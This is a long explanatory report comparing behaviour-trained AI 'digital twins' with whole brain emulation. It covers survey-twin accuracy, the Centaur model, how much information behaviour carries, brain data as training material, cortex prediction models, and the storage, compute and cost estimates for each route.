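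| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Model with the person's full survey answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

A correlation of 0.20 means that the twins' answers accounted for only about 4% (0.2²) of the variation between people. The figure isn't adjusted for inconsistency in people's own answers, so even an ideal twin would score below 1, but 0.20 is still low. Compared with demographics alone, the full survey answers improved the correlation but didn't make the predictions significantly more accurate. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Their demographic twins might both answer 3, while their full twins answer 3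 and 5. All four predictions are off by one, but only the full twins' answers show which person feels less in control.

The twins were also too similar to each other, with answers that varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their answers were closer to those of a model given no personal information than to those of the real person. They also showed more knowledge and better reasoning than the people they were meant to copy. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't solve these problems, and the best version reached a correlation of only 0.23.

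Some of this may be fixable. In the 2026 revision by Park and colleagues, the combined agents gave the same answer as the real person on 73% of survey questions and the same answer as a model with no personal information on 64%, so they had moved well away from the generic answer. But they were still too rational in the economic games. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer personality from a person's writing and found that most predictions stayed close to the population average. Because most people are near the average, such predictions can have a low average error and still miss what makes an unusual person unusual.

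### A model trained on people's choices

Instead of prompting a general-purpose model, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, trained a model specifically to predict human behaviour. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then added a small number of new weights to Meta's Llama 3.1 and trained those weights to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened earlier in the session.

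On people whose data it hadn't been trained on, Centaur had an average error of 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for psychologists' specialised models. The error is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the choice a person actually made. Centaur therefore typically assigned that choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. It also beat Llama on experiments unlike those in its training data, such as logic problems.

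Predicting a person's next choice is much easier than behaving like that person for a whole session. Suppose someone picks the left of two slot machines 55 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and then picks the right one 45 times. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice would be correct on 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but if it played by itself it would never switch machines.

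Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that Centaur had a milder form of this problem. In a similar game, it predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did. But when it played alone, it adapted only weakly after the better machine changed, and in some runs not at all. In another task, people explore more when they have more turns left, but Centaur didn't. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration on that task, so the two teams disagree about how human-like Centaur's behaviour is when it plays alone.

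In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from four tasks, or replaced them with an order to always press J. Centaur did worse but still beat the specialised models on all four. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on statistical patterns in the responses rather than understanding the task. The misleading order is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the transcript also showed people pressing other keys, so even a model that understood the order should not predict that they would obey it. Still, the experiment suggests that a lot of Centaur's accuracy comes from the choices a person has already made in that session.

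Two other critiques, *Not Even Wrong* (2025) and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), argue that matching people's outputs doesn't show that a model thinks as people do. This objection rules out calling Centaur an emulation, but for someone who only wants a likeness, it matters less than the failures in free play.

Centaur learned mostly about people in general. Its developers then used a larger dataset, of experiments with about 208,000 participants, to test whether personal details improve predictions (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*). They added facts such as age, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers to the prompts. The effect on predictions ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. These facts were much less detailed than a two-hour interview, and the transcripts already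 showed how each person had been behaving.

The same study found that turning a text predictor into a helpful assistant makes it worse at predicting people. In Alibaba's Qwen models, this loss grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. Assistants learn to give correct answers even to questions that people often get wrong. The most capable assistant may therefore be a poor starting point for a copy of a person, although training on human choices can improve a model's predictions of people, as it did for Centaur.

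### A gigabyte of behaviour

All these models used a few hours of data per person. A lifetime would provide more, but perhaps less than one might expect. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people act on information at only about 10 bits per second. A fast typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Other activities give similar figures, such as 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits, 18 for memorising a deck of cards and about 39 for speech.

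Someone awake for 16 hours a day would therefore produce, over 40 years,

40 × 365 × 16 × 3,600 seconds × 10 bits per second ≈ 8.4 × 10^9 bits,

or about one gigabyte. That is roughly a millionth of the 0.9 petabytes needed to list every synapse and its strength.

The rate depends on what counts as behaviour. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate includes only differences that change the outcome of a task. Pressing a key harder doesn't change the text, so it doesn't count. Zheng and Meister also leave out activities such as dancing, where it is hard to say what the outcome is. A friend might recognise someone by details the rate leaves out, such as a pause before a joke or a way of walking. But even if including them raised the rate a hundredfold, 40 years of behaviour would come to about 100 gigabytes, or about a ten-thousandth of the wiring estimate.

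A record of n bits can distinguish at most 2^n possibilities. If every arrangement in the synapse file were possible, an astronomical number of brains could have produced the same gigabyte of recorded behaviour. No software can therefore determine a brain's wiring from behaviour alone.

High-definition video takes about 5 million bits per second, according to The New York Times (2024), so filming those 40 waking years would produce about half a petabyte, more than half the size of the synapse file. This bigger recording wouldn't necessarily help, because most of it would show walls, streets and other people.

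### What a diary leaves out

Many of the brains that fit the record might behave identically in future, in which case the differences between them wouldn't matter to someone who wants only a likeness. But they matter when someone asks about an unrecorded memory. The diary-trained program described by Zanichelli and colleagues, for example, would probably make up an answer.

Suppose two people keep identical diaries, but only one of them got lost at a fair at age six. A program trained only on the diaries must treat both writers alike, so it can't be right about whether each of them got lost. Developers could teach it to admit ignorance instead of inventing a story, but it would still lack the memory that one of the writers has.

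Memories do affect behaviour indirectly. The child who got lost at the fair may have become an adult who dislikes crowds, and a good model might learn of this dislike from the diary. But many different childhoods could produce the same dislike, so the model couldn't infer from it what happened at the fair.

A diary is also a tiny sample of a life. At 500 words a day, 40 years of entries would contain about 7.3 million words. At five characters per word and one bit per character, that is about 4.6 megabytes, or less than half a percent of the gigabyte.

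A person could deliberately fill gaps in their record. Describing 10,000 memories in 100 words each would take about 100 hours of talking at 160 words a minute. Recordings, letters and interviews with relatives could add events the person had forgotten, but the model would then contain information the person didn't remember, and its developers would have to work out what to remove. The record would still lack private thoughts, memories that never came up and skills that are hard to put into words.

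### How much general knowledge can fill in

For other purposes, a small amount of personal data may be very useful, because a model trained on data about people in general already captures what is typical. The record has to supply only the ways in which someone differs from the model's predictions. If the model predicts that 90% of people with a certain background will answer "yes" to a question, a "yes" adds only −log2(0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits of information, while a "no" adds −log2(0.1) ≈ 3.3 bits.

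A 33-bit number is enough to identify one person among the world's eight billion or so, since log2(8 × 10^9) ≈ 33, but it doesn't describe that person. Like a passport number, it identifies someone only if a file already links it to their details, and no model has learned the details of everyone's childhood.

The interview study gives a more realistic idea of how quickly personal data help. At five bits per word, the average transcript contained only about four kilobytes of information. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of the transcript, the share of survey answers matched fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. About 24 minutes of conversation may therefore be enough for a model to learn most of what it can from a two-hour interview about someone's broad attitudes. The result also suggests that longer interviews alone won't close the remaining gap.

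Most of a brain's wiring may have little to do with what makes a person's behaviour distinctive. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. The genome adds at most 0.8 gigabytes. The total is about a ten-thousandth of the 50 terabytes they estimate for synaptic strengths alone, so they conclude that the brain has plenty of room for redundant or inefficient storage.

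One objection is that people absorb far more than they notice. Experiments on kittens raised among vertical stripes address part of this objection. The kittens' visual systems adapted, but narrowing the expected range of angles from 180 degrees to 40 takes only log2(180/40) ≈ 2 bits. This shows that one kind of unconscious learning needs little information, but other kinds may need more. The total also leaves out chance events during development, which give even genetically identical worms different wiring. Some of these events may affect a person's temperament, and neither the genome nor a record of what the person saw and heard would reveal them.

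Even if Zheng and Meister are right, someone trying to copy a person from behaviour would still have to find the few gigabytes that matter. A lifetime of behaviour is about the right size to contain them, but people mostly repeat themselves, and forty years of ordering the same coffee reveals almost nothing else about them.

### When a likeness is enough

A behavioural likeness is most useful when the questions it is asked resemble the data it was built from and mistakes do little harm. A program trained on someone's emails could draft replies for that person to check. One trained on a scientist's papers and lectures could explain their published views. A family might value a program that told a dead relative's recorded stories in a familiar voice, but they would need to know which stories came from recordings and which the program had generated.

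Social scientists hope to test policies and theories on simulated people, though Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* cautions that the methods aren't yet reliable. The simulations don't have to copy each person perfectly, because errors in opposite directions cancel out when answers are averaged, but the twins' errors often went in the same direction. Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins' average answer to a question was about as accurate as the average from a random sample of ten real people, so a researcher could often do better with a small survey.

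A likeness is a poor substitute for a person when the answer depends on something only that person knew, such as what a witness saw. Letting it make decisions for someone in unfamiliar situations is also risky, because the twins did badly on new questions and the agents did badly when money was involved. It can't meet the standard for a personal emulation, which has to keep most of the person's memories and skills, including those nobody recorded.

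Behavioural records could still help build an emulation from a scan. If the wiring were known and only a few thousand general settings were uncertain, such as how strongly each type of neuron responds to dopamine, a gigabyte of behavioural records might be enough to narrow them down. Modellers could adjust the settings until the emulation spoke and made choices as the person had, then test it on records they had held back.

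## Can brain data improve AI without a full copy?

Brain data can help AI developers long before anyone can copy a brain. Developers can borrow design principles from neuroscience, add brain recordings to an ordinary AI model's training data, or train a model to predict brain activity. Borrowed principles helped shape today's neural networks, but adding recordings has so far brought only modest gains. Models that predict brain activity are improving quickly, but they are mostly tools for neuroscientists.

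### Borrowing design principles

The idea for artificial neural networks came from the brain, and each unit adds up weighted inputs much as a very simplified neuron would. According to *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026), research on nervous systems also inspired convolutional networks, which recognise images, and deep reinforcement learning.

Convolutional networks show how much a single principle can be worth. Neurons early in the visual system each respond to a small patch of the scene, and many respond to the same feature in different places. A convolutional network imitates this by applying one small set of weights, called a filter, across the whole image. Connecting every pixel of a 224 × 224 image to every unit in a layer of the same size would take

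50,176 × 50,176 ≈ 2.5 billion weights.

A filter that covers a 3 × 3 patch needs nine weights, and a layer with 64 such filters needs 576. This reduction in weights is based on a fact about brains that can be stated in one sentence.

Recent progress owes much less to neuroscience. The transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, came out of research on machine translation. Since then, most gains have come from more text, more computing power and practice on tasks whose answers can be checked. Reinforcement learning grew partly out of psychologists' studies of how animals learn from rewards, but developers who score a group of answers and reinforce the best ones aren't trying to reproduce a brain circuit.

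Some researchers are still looking for principles to borrow from the brain. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) describes methods inspired by the genome, which is far too small to list a brain's connections. In one, a small network generates the weights of a much larger one. This forces the larger network's weights to follow general rules, and the larger network can work well before it is trained itself.

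### Recordings as extra training data

Most experiments that train AI on human brain recordings use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of nearby neurons. *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025) describes a typical method. Researchers start with a model that already processes speech and give it the same audio that a volunteer heard in the scanner. An added layer turns the model's internal activity into a predicted response for each voxel of the scan. Training then adjusts the model's weights to reduce

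error = sum over voxels of (predicted response − measured response)².

That study tuned a separate model for each volunteer. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) instead converts several people's scans to a common map of about 30,000 voxels and tunes one model on all of them.

Mineault and colleagues and *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control* (2026) summarise experiments of this kind:

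| Recordings | Type of model | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys' primary visual cortex | Image recognition | Copes better with distorted images |
| A later stage of monkeys' visual system | Image recognition | Agrees more with people's answers and is harder to fool |
| fMRI of people listening to stories | Speech | Better at recognising speech and identifying types of sentence |
| fMRI of bilingual people | Language | Better at multilingual tasks |
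| fMRI of people making moral decisions | Language | No improvement |

Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, describe the gains from brain data as modest and hard to interpret. Adding structured noise to the training, or filtering out fine detail, can also make a model more robust, so some of the benefit may have little to do with brains.

Lewis and colleagues also calculated what recordings could be worth in a simplified mathematical model. A learner has to predict an answer from many input features, and the recordings help by showing which features the brain responds to, so the learner can give the others less weight. The value of the recordings, v, is the number of extra task examples that would improve the learner equally. With unlimited recordings and many task examples, it levels off at

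v = σ² (d − k)² / (d × m²).

Here d is the number of input features, k is the number of independent features that the recordings reveal, σ² is the amount of noise in the answers, and m measures how strongly the task depends on features that the recordings miss. If d is 1,000, k is 100, σ² is 1 and m is 0.05, then v is 324,000. A developer with the recordings and 324,000 task examples would do as well as one with 648,000 examples and no recordings. For a developer with 100 million examples, the same recordings would reduce the number of examples needed by only 0.3%.

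Real brains and tasks are much more complicated than this model, but the result suggests that brain recordings will help most where other training data are scarce. Leading language models train on trillions of tokens, so they are probably among the systems that would benefit least.

Recordings also have to compete with simply watching people or asking them questions. Mineault and colleagues compared how much information people convey through behaviour with how much researchers have decoded from their brains:

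| Source | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Speech | 39 |
| Most other behaviour | Up to about 10 |
| Electrodes implanted in the brain | 7–13 |
| fMRI | 3–7 |
| Wearable magnetic sensors, in a spelling task | 1.3 |

The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but a scanner costs far more per hour than a questionnaire. Behavioural data can produce similar benefits. In one approach, training vision models on people's judgments of which images were most alike made the models more robust and better at learning from a few examples.

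Mineault and colleagues therefore recommend looking for cases where behaviour doesn't provide enough information. For example, a driver may avoid an accident without being able to explain how, and a person's intentions may differ from what they say. Donoso proposes saving scarce brain data for the most valuable steps in training, such as using a person's brain response to an answer as a reward signal. Researchers have barely tried this for higher-level thinking.

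### A model of the mouse visual cortex

In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict brain activity. They pooled more than 900 minutes of calcium imaging recordings from eight mice watching natural videos, covering about 66,000 neurons.

Their model has four parts. One uses the mouse's eye position to estimate what it can see, and another tracks its running and pupil size. A large "core" turns this information into visual features, and a "readout" combines the features to predict each neuron's activity. To model a new mouse, the team kept the core fixed and fitted only the other three parts.

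The score is the correlation between the predictions and the recorded activity, divided by the best correlation a perfect model could achieve despite the noise, so a perfect model would score 1. The table shows how much recording the model needed from each of four new mice to reach two scores.

| Test | With the shared core | Trained only on that mouse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 on new natural videos | Under 30 minutes | Over 60 minutes |
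| 0.55 on drifting striped patterns | 16 minutes | Over an hour |

The striped patterns are a harder test because no part of the model was trained on them. The shared core also improved predictions for still images, flashing dots and moving noise. For the 11% of neurons most sensitive to the angle of a line, the model's estimate of the preferred angle was typically within 4 degrees of the measured angle.

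The core contains what the mice had in common, while the readout contains what was specific to each animal. Each neuron's readout has 514 numbers, and the team had to record the neuron in a living mouse to find them. An emulation built from a dead brain would have to infer those numbers from anatomy. There is some evidence that the two are linked. In the MICrONS mouse, a neuron's readout predicted which of 11 anatomical types it belonged to with 32% accuracy, compared with 9% for guessing. That link is far too weak to reconstruct an individual neuron's behaviour from its anatomy.

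The model also covers only excitatory neurons in parts of the visual system, in mice that were watching passively. It doesn't learn or make decisions. Its internal steps don't have to match the mouse's, so it is a simulation by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition.

### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

Several organisations are now trying to build similar models of human brains, although they can't record individual neurons in healthy people. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford, the brain-implant company Neuralink and others released or began building such models of human or mouse brains that year. Meta presented its model in March in *Introducing TRIBE v2*.

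Adeli (2026), in *Noema*, describes a model of the human visual system, trained on fMRI, that can simulate how a change in one region's activity would affect other regions. The simulated responses matched the correlations between regions in real scans better than a simple baseline did. Matching correlations is a weaker test than stimulating a region and measuring how others respond, because two regions can vary together without either one driving the other.

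The Stanford Digital Brain Project, launched on 2 November 2026, would provide much more data, with 14,000 hours of scans planned over five years, or about 140 hours for each of roughly 100 volunteers. *Open-fMIND* combines 322 public fMRI datasets totaling 6,044 hours from 11,379 people, or about 32 minutes each. Long recordings of each person help because fMRI is noisy, and Mineault and colleagues recommend at least tens of hours per person for training AI.

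According to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), the project will have ten campaigns, each covering different mental functions. In the first, volunteers will watch and listen to scenes, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. The team plans to make its data and models freely available to researchers. Chan's *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026) reported on 11 November that the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit volunteers.

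The scans will leave out most of what individual neurons do. The project's fMRI scanner has a resolution of about a millimetre, so each voxel of cortex covers about 16,000 neurons. Suppose a voxel's signal depended only on how many of its neurons were active, and exactly half of them were. The number of different patterns that would produce the same signal is

16,000! / (8,000! × 8,000!) ≈ 2^15,993.

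fMRI is also slow. Studies often take one measurement every two seconds, about a thousand times the length of a spike, and the change in blood oxygen lags behind the neurons by several seconds. The Stanford team will therefore also scan volunteers with a helmet that detects the brain's magnetic fields. It can follow activity from one millisecond to the next, but it is poor at showing where the activity comes from.

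The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute hopes that a model constrained by both kinds of scan and by people's behaviour will show more detail than either scan alone. Its "super-resolution" hypothesis is that such a model could rival recordings made inside the brain. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) reports the encouraging result that tuning a model on slow scans helped it predict faster signals from electrodes on the brain's surface. But those electrodes, like the scans, pick up many neurons at once, so the result doesn't show that a model can recover the activity of single cells.

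Software can sharpen a blurry photograph of a crowd by adding realistic faces, but they won't be the faces of the people who were there. A brain model could similarly fill in details typical of human brains, but it couldn't recover the synapses that hold one volunteer's memories unless differences in those synapses left a detectable trace in the scans.

The Transmitter reports that questions remain about whether the project is feasible and scientifically useful. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether a model that predicts brain activity helps explain it, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body too. The project aims to build a "digital twin", but Ruohan Zhang, quoted in University of Warwick's *how close are we to a digital twin human brain*, argues that a digital twin must represent a specific person and stay connected to that person's brain through data. A single model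 of what 100 volunteers have in common wouldn't meet that standard.

### Lower-fidelity copies

Other researchers have proposed approximate copies of individual animals. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a meeting of thirty researchers, some of whom proposed "Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads". They would film a mouse and record the sounds around it throughout its life, then use machine learning to infer an artificial network that behaves the same way. They would also scan the mouse's connectome to check the result. The project would succeed if the model of a two-year-old mouse reacted to new tasks as the real mouse did. The group estimated the cost at about $10 million.

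Many different networks could produce the same filmed behaviour, so success would depend on how many of them the connectome ruled out. The team would therefore have to use the connectome to build the network as well as to check it afterwards. The cost estimate also looks low, since even Schons's most optimistic estimate for a mouse connectome is $100 million.

Mineault and colleagues discuss a related idea called embodied digital twins. Researchers would train a model on an animal's brain activity and behaviour, then connect it to a virtual body. This would need less biological detail than an emulation, which Mineault and colleagues expect to take many years and a great deal of computing power. However, nobody knows which details are safe to leave out.

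Mineault and colleagues mainly want to make AI safer. People usually cope well with unfamiliar situations, understand what others mean and can cooperate, and AI that shared the mechanisms behind these abilities might be more reliable. People also fight wars and deceive each other, so the researchers suggest copying selected abilities rather than whole minds. One of their proposals, brain-informed process supervision, would train a model to match both brain activity during a task and the final answer.

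In 2024 they knew of no clear demonstration that brain data had made a model safer. The idea has since attracted more interest. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) discusses brain-informed process supervision and warns that treating brain data as a general resource for AI will encourage companies to collect more of it. But the gains reported since 2024 have mostly been in speech, hearing and language, so they provide little evidence about whether brain data can improve a model's moral judgment.

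### Would emulation research speed up AI?

Partial progress towards emulation might help AI developers before anyone can build an emulation. Carl Shulman and Anna Salamon made an early version of this argument, and others have developed it since. An emulation must reproduce every important part of the brain, but an AI developer can use one part without the rest. Suppose researchers still have to work out 20 parts, and only one would improve AI by itself. If they work out the parts in random order, there is a 95% chance that the useful one won't come last.

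The most valuable part might be a learning rule. Children learn to talk and reason from far less language than current models use, and a developer who knew how they do this could try to build AI that learns as efficiently. Researchers might also create more capable AI while trying to fill gaps in an emulation. If they don't know how a circuit works and train an artificial substitute until the whole system performs well, the system may become more capable without becoming more human.

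People who make this argument worry that emulation research could bring forward powerful AI that nobody knows how to control. Supporters of emulation hope that software based on human brains would share human values and help keep other AI safe. The Foresight Institute reports no consensus on whether the research would speed up AI. Secrecy might reduce the risk, but it could be hard to maintain because a project this large would involve many people and its tools would be useful elsewhere.

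The main reply is that AI now gains little from neuroscience. Developers have made rapid progress without detailed knowledge of the brain, and tuning models on brain recordings has helped only modestly. As AI improves by other means, a discovery about the brain also has to be bigger to make a difference.

This is a good reason to doubt that today's brain recordings will speed up AI much. It is weaker evidence about future discoveries, because the tuning experiments tested only whether a model benefits from imitating brain activity, not what developers could do with the brain's learning rules, which nobody yet knows in enough detail to copy.

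The risk therefore probably depends on which data researchers collect. Plasticity rules are mostly shared data, and a rule that explains how people learn so efficiently could be useful in any AI system. A map of the synapses that hold one person's childhood memories would be essential for a personal emulation but almost useless to an AI company. Tools for making such maps are harder to classify, because researchers could also use them to study how brains learn.

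## How do the two routes compare in data and cost?

A list of every synapse in a human brain would take up only about seven times as much storage as the text that trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Emulation is still far more expensive because that list doesn't exist yet. Researchers would have to extract it from images over a million times larger than the list, and they might not learn for years whether they had measured the right things. AI developers start with text that people have already written, and their software can check each prediction immediately.

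| | Behaviour-matching AI | Generic emulation | Personal emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | What people write and do, and results on checkable tasks | Wiring, molecules and activity from many brains | One person's wiring and molecules, plus rules learned from other brains |
| Volume | 40–190 terabytes | About 1 petabyte of wiring, from 2–2.8 zettabytes of images, plus recordings | The same, or about 50 petabytes if every synapse needs hundreds of molecular values |
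| Does it exist already? | Mostly, for text and code; much less for physical skills | No; researchers have imaged less than a millionth of a human brain in enough detail | No, and the chance to collect it ends if the brain decays |
| Cost of acquiring it | Low for public text, higher for expert work and robot data | Roughly $4–100 billion for a scan if software does nearly all the proofreading, plus up to $10 billion for plasticity rules | About the same for the first person, then perhaps tens of billions each |
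| What developers can reuse | Almost everything | Almost everything, including the finished emulation | The tools and plasticity rules, but not the scan |
| How quickly an error shows | Immediately for text, often within hours for checkable tasks | Days to years, through comparison with living animals and people | Possibly never, because the scan destroys the original |

The total cost depends heavily on whether scans can be reused. One scan could be enough for any number of generic emulations, but every personal emulation needs its own. If later scans cost $30 billion each, scanning 100 people would cost about $3 trillion.

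### Are bytes of text and wiring comparable?

The table below compares the files by size and by what they would cost to store at $20 per terabyte per month.

| File | Bytes | Storage per month |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training text | 1.3 × 10^14 | $2,600 |
| One brain's list of synapses | 8.7 × 10^14 | $17,000 |
| The world's usable public text | 1.2 × 10^15 | $24,000 |
| Images of one brain, compressed 128 times | 1.6–2.2 × 10^19 | $320–440 million |
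| The same images, uncompressed | 2–2.8 × 10^21 | $40–56 billion |

The uncompressed images would fill about an eighth to a sixth of the world's digital storage, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at about 16 zettabytes in 2025. Moving the data would be easier than storing it, since imaging a whole brain in a year would produce about 600 terabits per second, and Google's data centres have carried up to 13,000.

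The factor of seven between the training text and the synapse list is a little misleading, though, because the text is a language model's raw material, while the list is close to a finished product. Comparing the same stage of each makes emulation look much harder. An emulation's raw material is the images, which take up roughly 18 million times as much space as the text. The finished product of AI training is a set of weights. Schons estimates that the leading models of late 2025 have around 10^12 weights, which would take up 2 terabytes at two bytes each. The synapse list is over 400 times that size.

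Both files could also be compressed. At about one bit per character, the training text would shrink to roughly 16 terabytes. Knowing the paths of the neurons' branches might shrink the synapse list to 0.2 petabytes, about 12 times the size of the compressed text. Compression therefore leaves the original ratio about the same, although the map of the branches would take up extra space.

A more serious difference is that text is replaceable. If DeepSeek had lost a random 1% of its training text, the scaling law suggests that the model's average error would have risen by only about 0.0002, and the company could have found other text. If researchers lost 1% of one person's synapses, they would have no other source for those 1.7 trillion connections. The emulation might still work, because brains store some information redundantly, but nobody could tell in advance what information was missing.

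### Getting the data and finding mistakes

People wrote most of the training text for their own reasons, so AI developers don't have to pay the full cost of producing it. If a scan cost $100 billion, each megabyte of the synapse list would cost about $115. At that price, DeepSeek's training text would have cost $15 billion. Even at the most optimistic scanning cost of $4 billion, the text would have cost $600 million.

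Emulation researchers also get far less feedback. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro involved checking about 33 trillion predictions. An emulation team has to scan a brain and build a model before it can find out whether the model behaves correctly. In one expansion method described by Zanichelli and colleagues, the steps from fixation to imaging alone take four to five days. If a whole cycle of scanning and testing took two months in mice, which is optimistic, the team could correct its methods only six times a year. More computing power would speed up the tracing and modelling, but not the chemistry.

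### Computing power and memory

Nobody knows how much computing power an emulation needs, because nobody knows how much detail it needs. The 2008 roadmap's estimates for a human brain ran from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second. Zanichelli and colleagues worked out two narrower cases. The simpler one uses point neurons. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments, with equations for the ion channels in each, and includes short-term plasticity at the synapses. It updates everything 10,000 times a second, which requires:

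Neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 3.45 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations per second

Synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 8 × 10^4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second

Synapses account for 98% of the total. Even this version leaves out long-term plasticity, neuromodulators and glia, so the emulation couldn't form lasting memories.

Most of the computation for synapses is unnecessary, because very little happens at a synapse between spikes. A program could instead update each synapse only when a spike arrives. If each update took 100 operations and each synapse received one spike a second, the synapses would need only 1.7 × 10^16 operations per second. The total would fall about 44-fold, to 3.2 × 10^17 operations per second. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, since the program would have to track a vast number of spikes and send them between chips.

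Memory would then become the main constraint. At 16 bytes per synapse, the emulation needs 2.7 petabytes of fast memory. An H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, has 80 gigabytes, so the emulation would need about 34,000 of them. One 2026 estimate gives a range of 10,000 to 40,000, depending mainly on how many weak synapses the emulation can do without. That estimate allows for long-term plasticity and assumes that each spike triggers its own updates. Schons suggests about 20,000 chips.

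Renting 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. The price of a scan would cover 11 to 285 years of running the emulation. The same chips could run well over a thousand copies of a leading language model, assuming 8 to 16 chips per copy.

Some existing machines have enough memory. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has 5.4 petabytes. But moving data around a machine this large is slow, and the problem has been getting worse. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing speed has improved about threefold every two years, while the speed of reading memory has improved 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, those rates compound to about 240-fold, 10-fold and 5-fold, so processors spend more and more of their time waiting for data.

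### A simulation with 86 billion neurons

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai has already simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a network of 86 billion simple spiking neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, running on 14,012 graphics chips.

One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired about 30 times a second. The often-quoted speed of 1/120 of real time is therefore the slowest case. According to Schons, the team simulated about five minutes of activity, which would take ten hours at that speed. The chips spent much of their time waiting for messages from one another. The simulation was still considerably faster than an earlier Japanese simulation of the cerebellum, which had 68 billion neurons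 and ran 578 times slower than real time.

The Fudan team had no synaptic map, so they scanned one of the paper's authors with MRI and divided the brain into about 24,000 blocks, averaging 3.6 million neurons each. They used the scan to estimate how likely neurons in one block were to connect to neurons in another. The program then chose the individual connections at random, so the model contained none of that person's actual synapses.

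The model also had only about 560 synapses per neuron, compared with about 2,000 in a brain with 170 trillion synapses. Limited memory helps explain the difference. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), another paper on the system, reports that each chip had 16 gigabytes of memory, for a total of about 224 terabytes. A model with 170 trillion synapses would have had only 1.3 bytes per synapse.

To set synapse strengths, Lu and colleagues adjusted a smaller model until its predicted blood-oxygen signals matched the author's scans. They then drew the larger model's strengths at random from the same distributions. At rest, the correlation between the predicted and measured signals was 0.93, but this mostly shows how well the fitting worked. In a harder test, in which the author looked at pictures, the team fitted the model's activity only in the visual area where the signals entered and let the model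 generate the rest. The average correlation across the brain was 0.53.

The synapses had fixed strengths, so the model couldn't learn. It showed that a machine can run a network with as many neurons as a human brain, but not that anyone knows how those neurons should be connected.

### Why matching the brain's abilities may take less

After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith (2020) judged in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. The detailed emulation needs 14,000 times as much. Carlsmith also gave less than a 10% chance that the tasks would require more than 10^21 operations per second.

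The estimates differ because the two routes have different goals. Carlsmith defined a task by its inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. A program can do this by any method, but an emulation has to do it the way the brain does and reproduce everything else the brain does at the chosen level of detail.

A simple calculation shows how much the level of detail matters. Suppose each synapse receives one spike a second, and a program can capture everything relevant about that spike in ten operations. The total is

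1.7 × 10^14 × 1 × 10 = 1.7 × 10^15 operations per second,

which is close to Carlsmith's estimate. The detailed emulation instead performs 80,000 operations per second for every synapse. Much of that work may turn out to be unnecessary, even for an emulation. But its developers would have to show that leaving it out doesn't change the person, whereas AI developers only have to check that the program still does its job.

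In theory, a single H100 can perform about 10^15 low-precision operations per second. One chip may still not be enough for human-level AI, because Carlsmith's estimate assumes that memory isn't a constraint and that the software already exists. Training a model also takes far more computing than running it.

If researchers ever had a working emulation, they could try to train a smaller network to imitate it with less computation. The smaller network might be good enough for many purposes, but it could fail in unfamiliar situations.

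### People and money

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The total is probably below 5,000 even if it includes people doing related work in neuroscience, hardware and software. Funding for emulation may be only tens of millions of dollars a year, while capital spending on AI is hundreds of billions, roughly 10,000 times as much. Most of the AI money pays for computing, whereas a project to emulate a human brain would have to spend most of its money on measurement.

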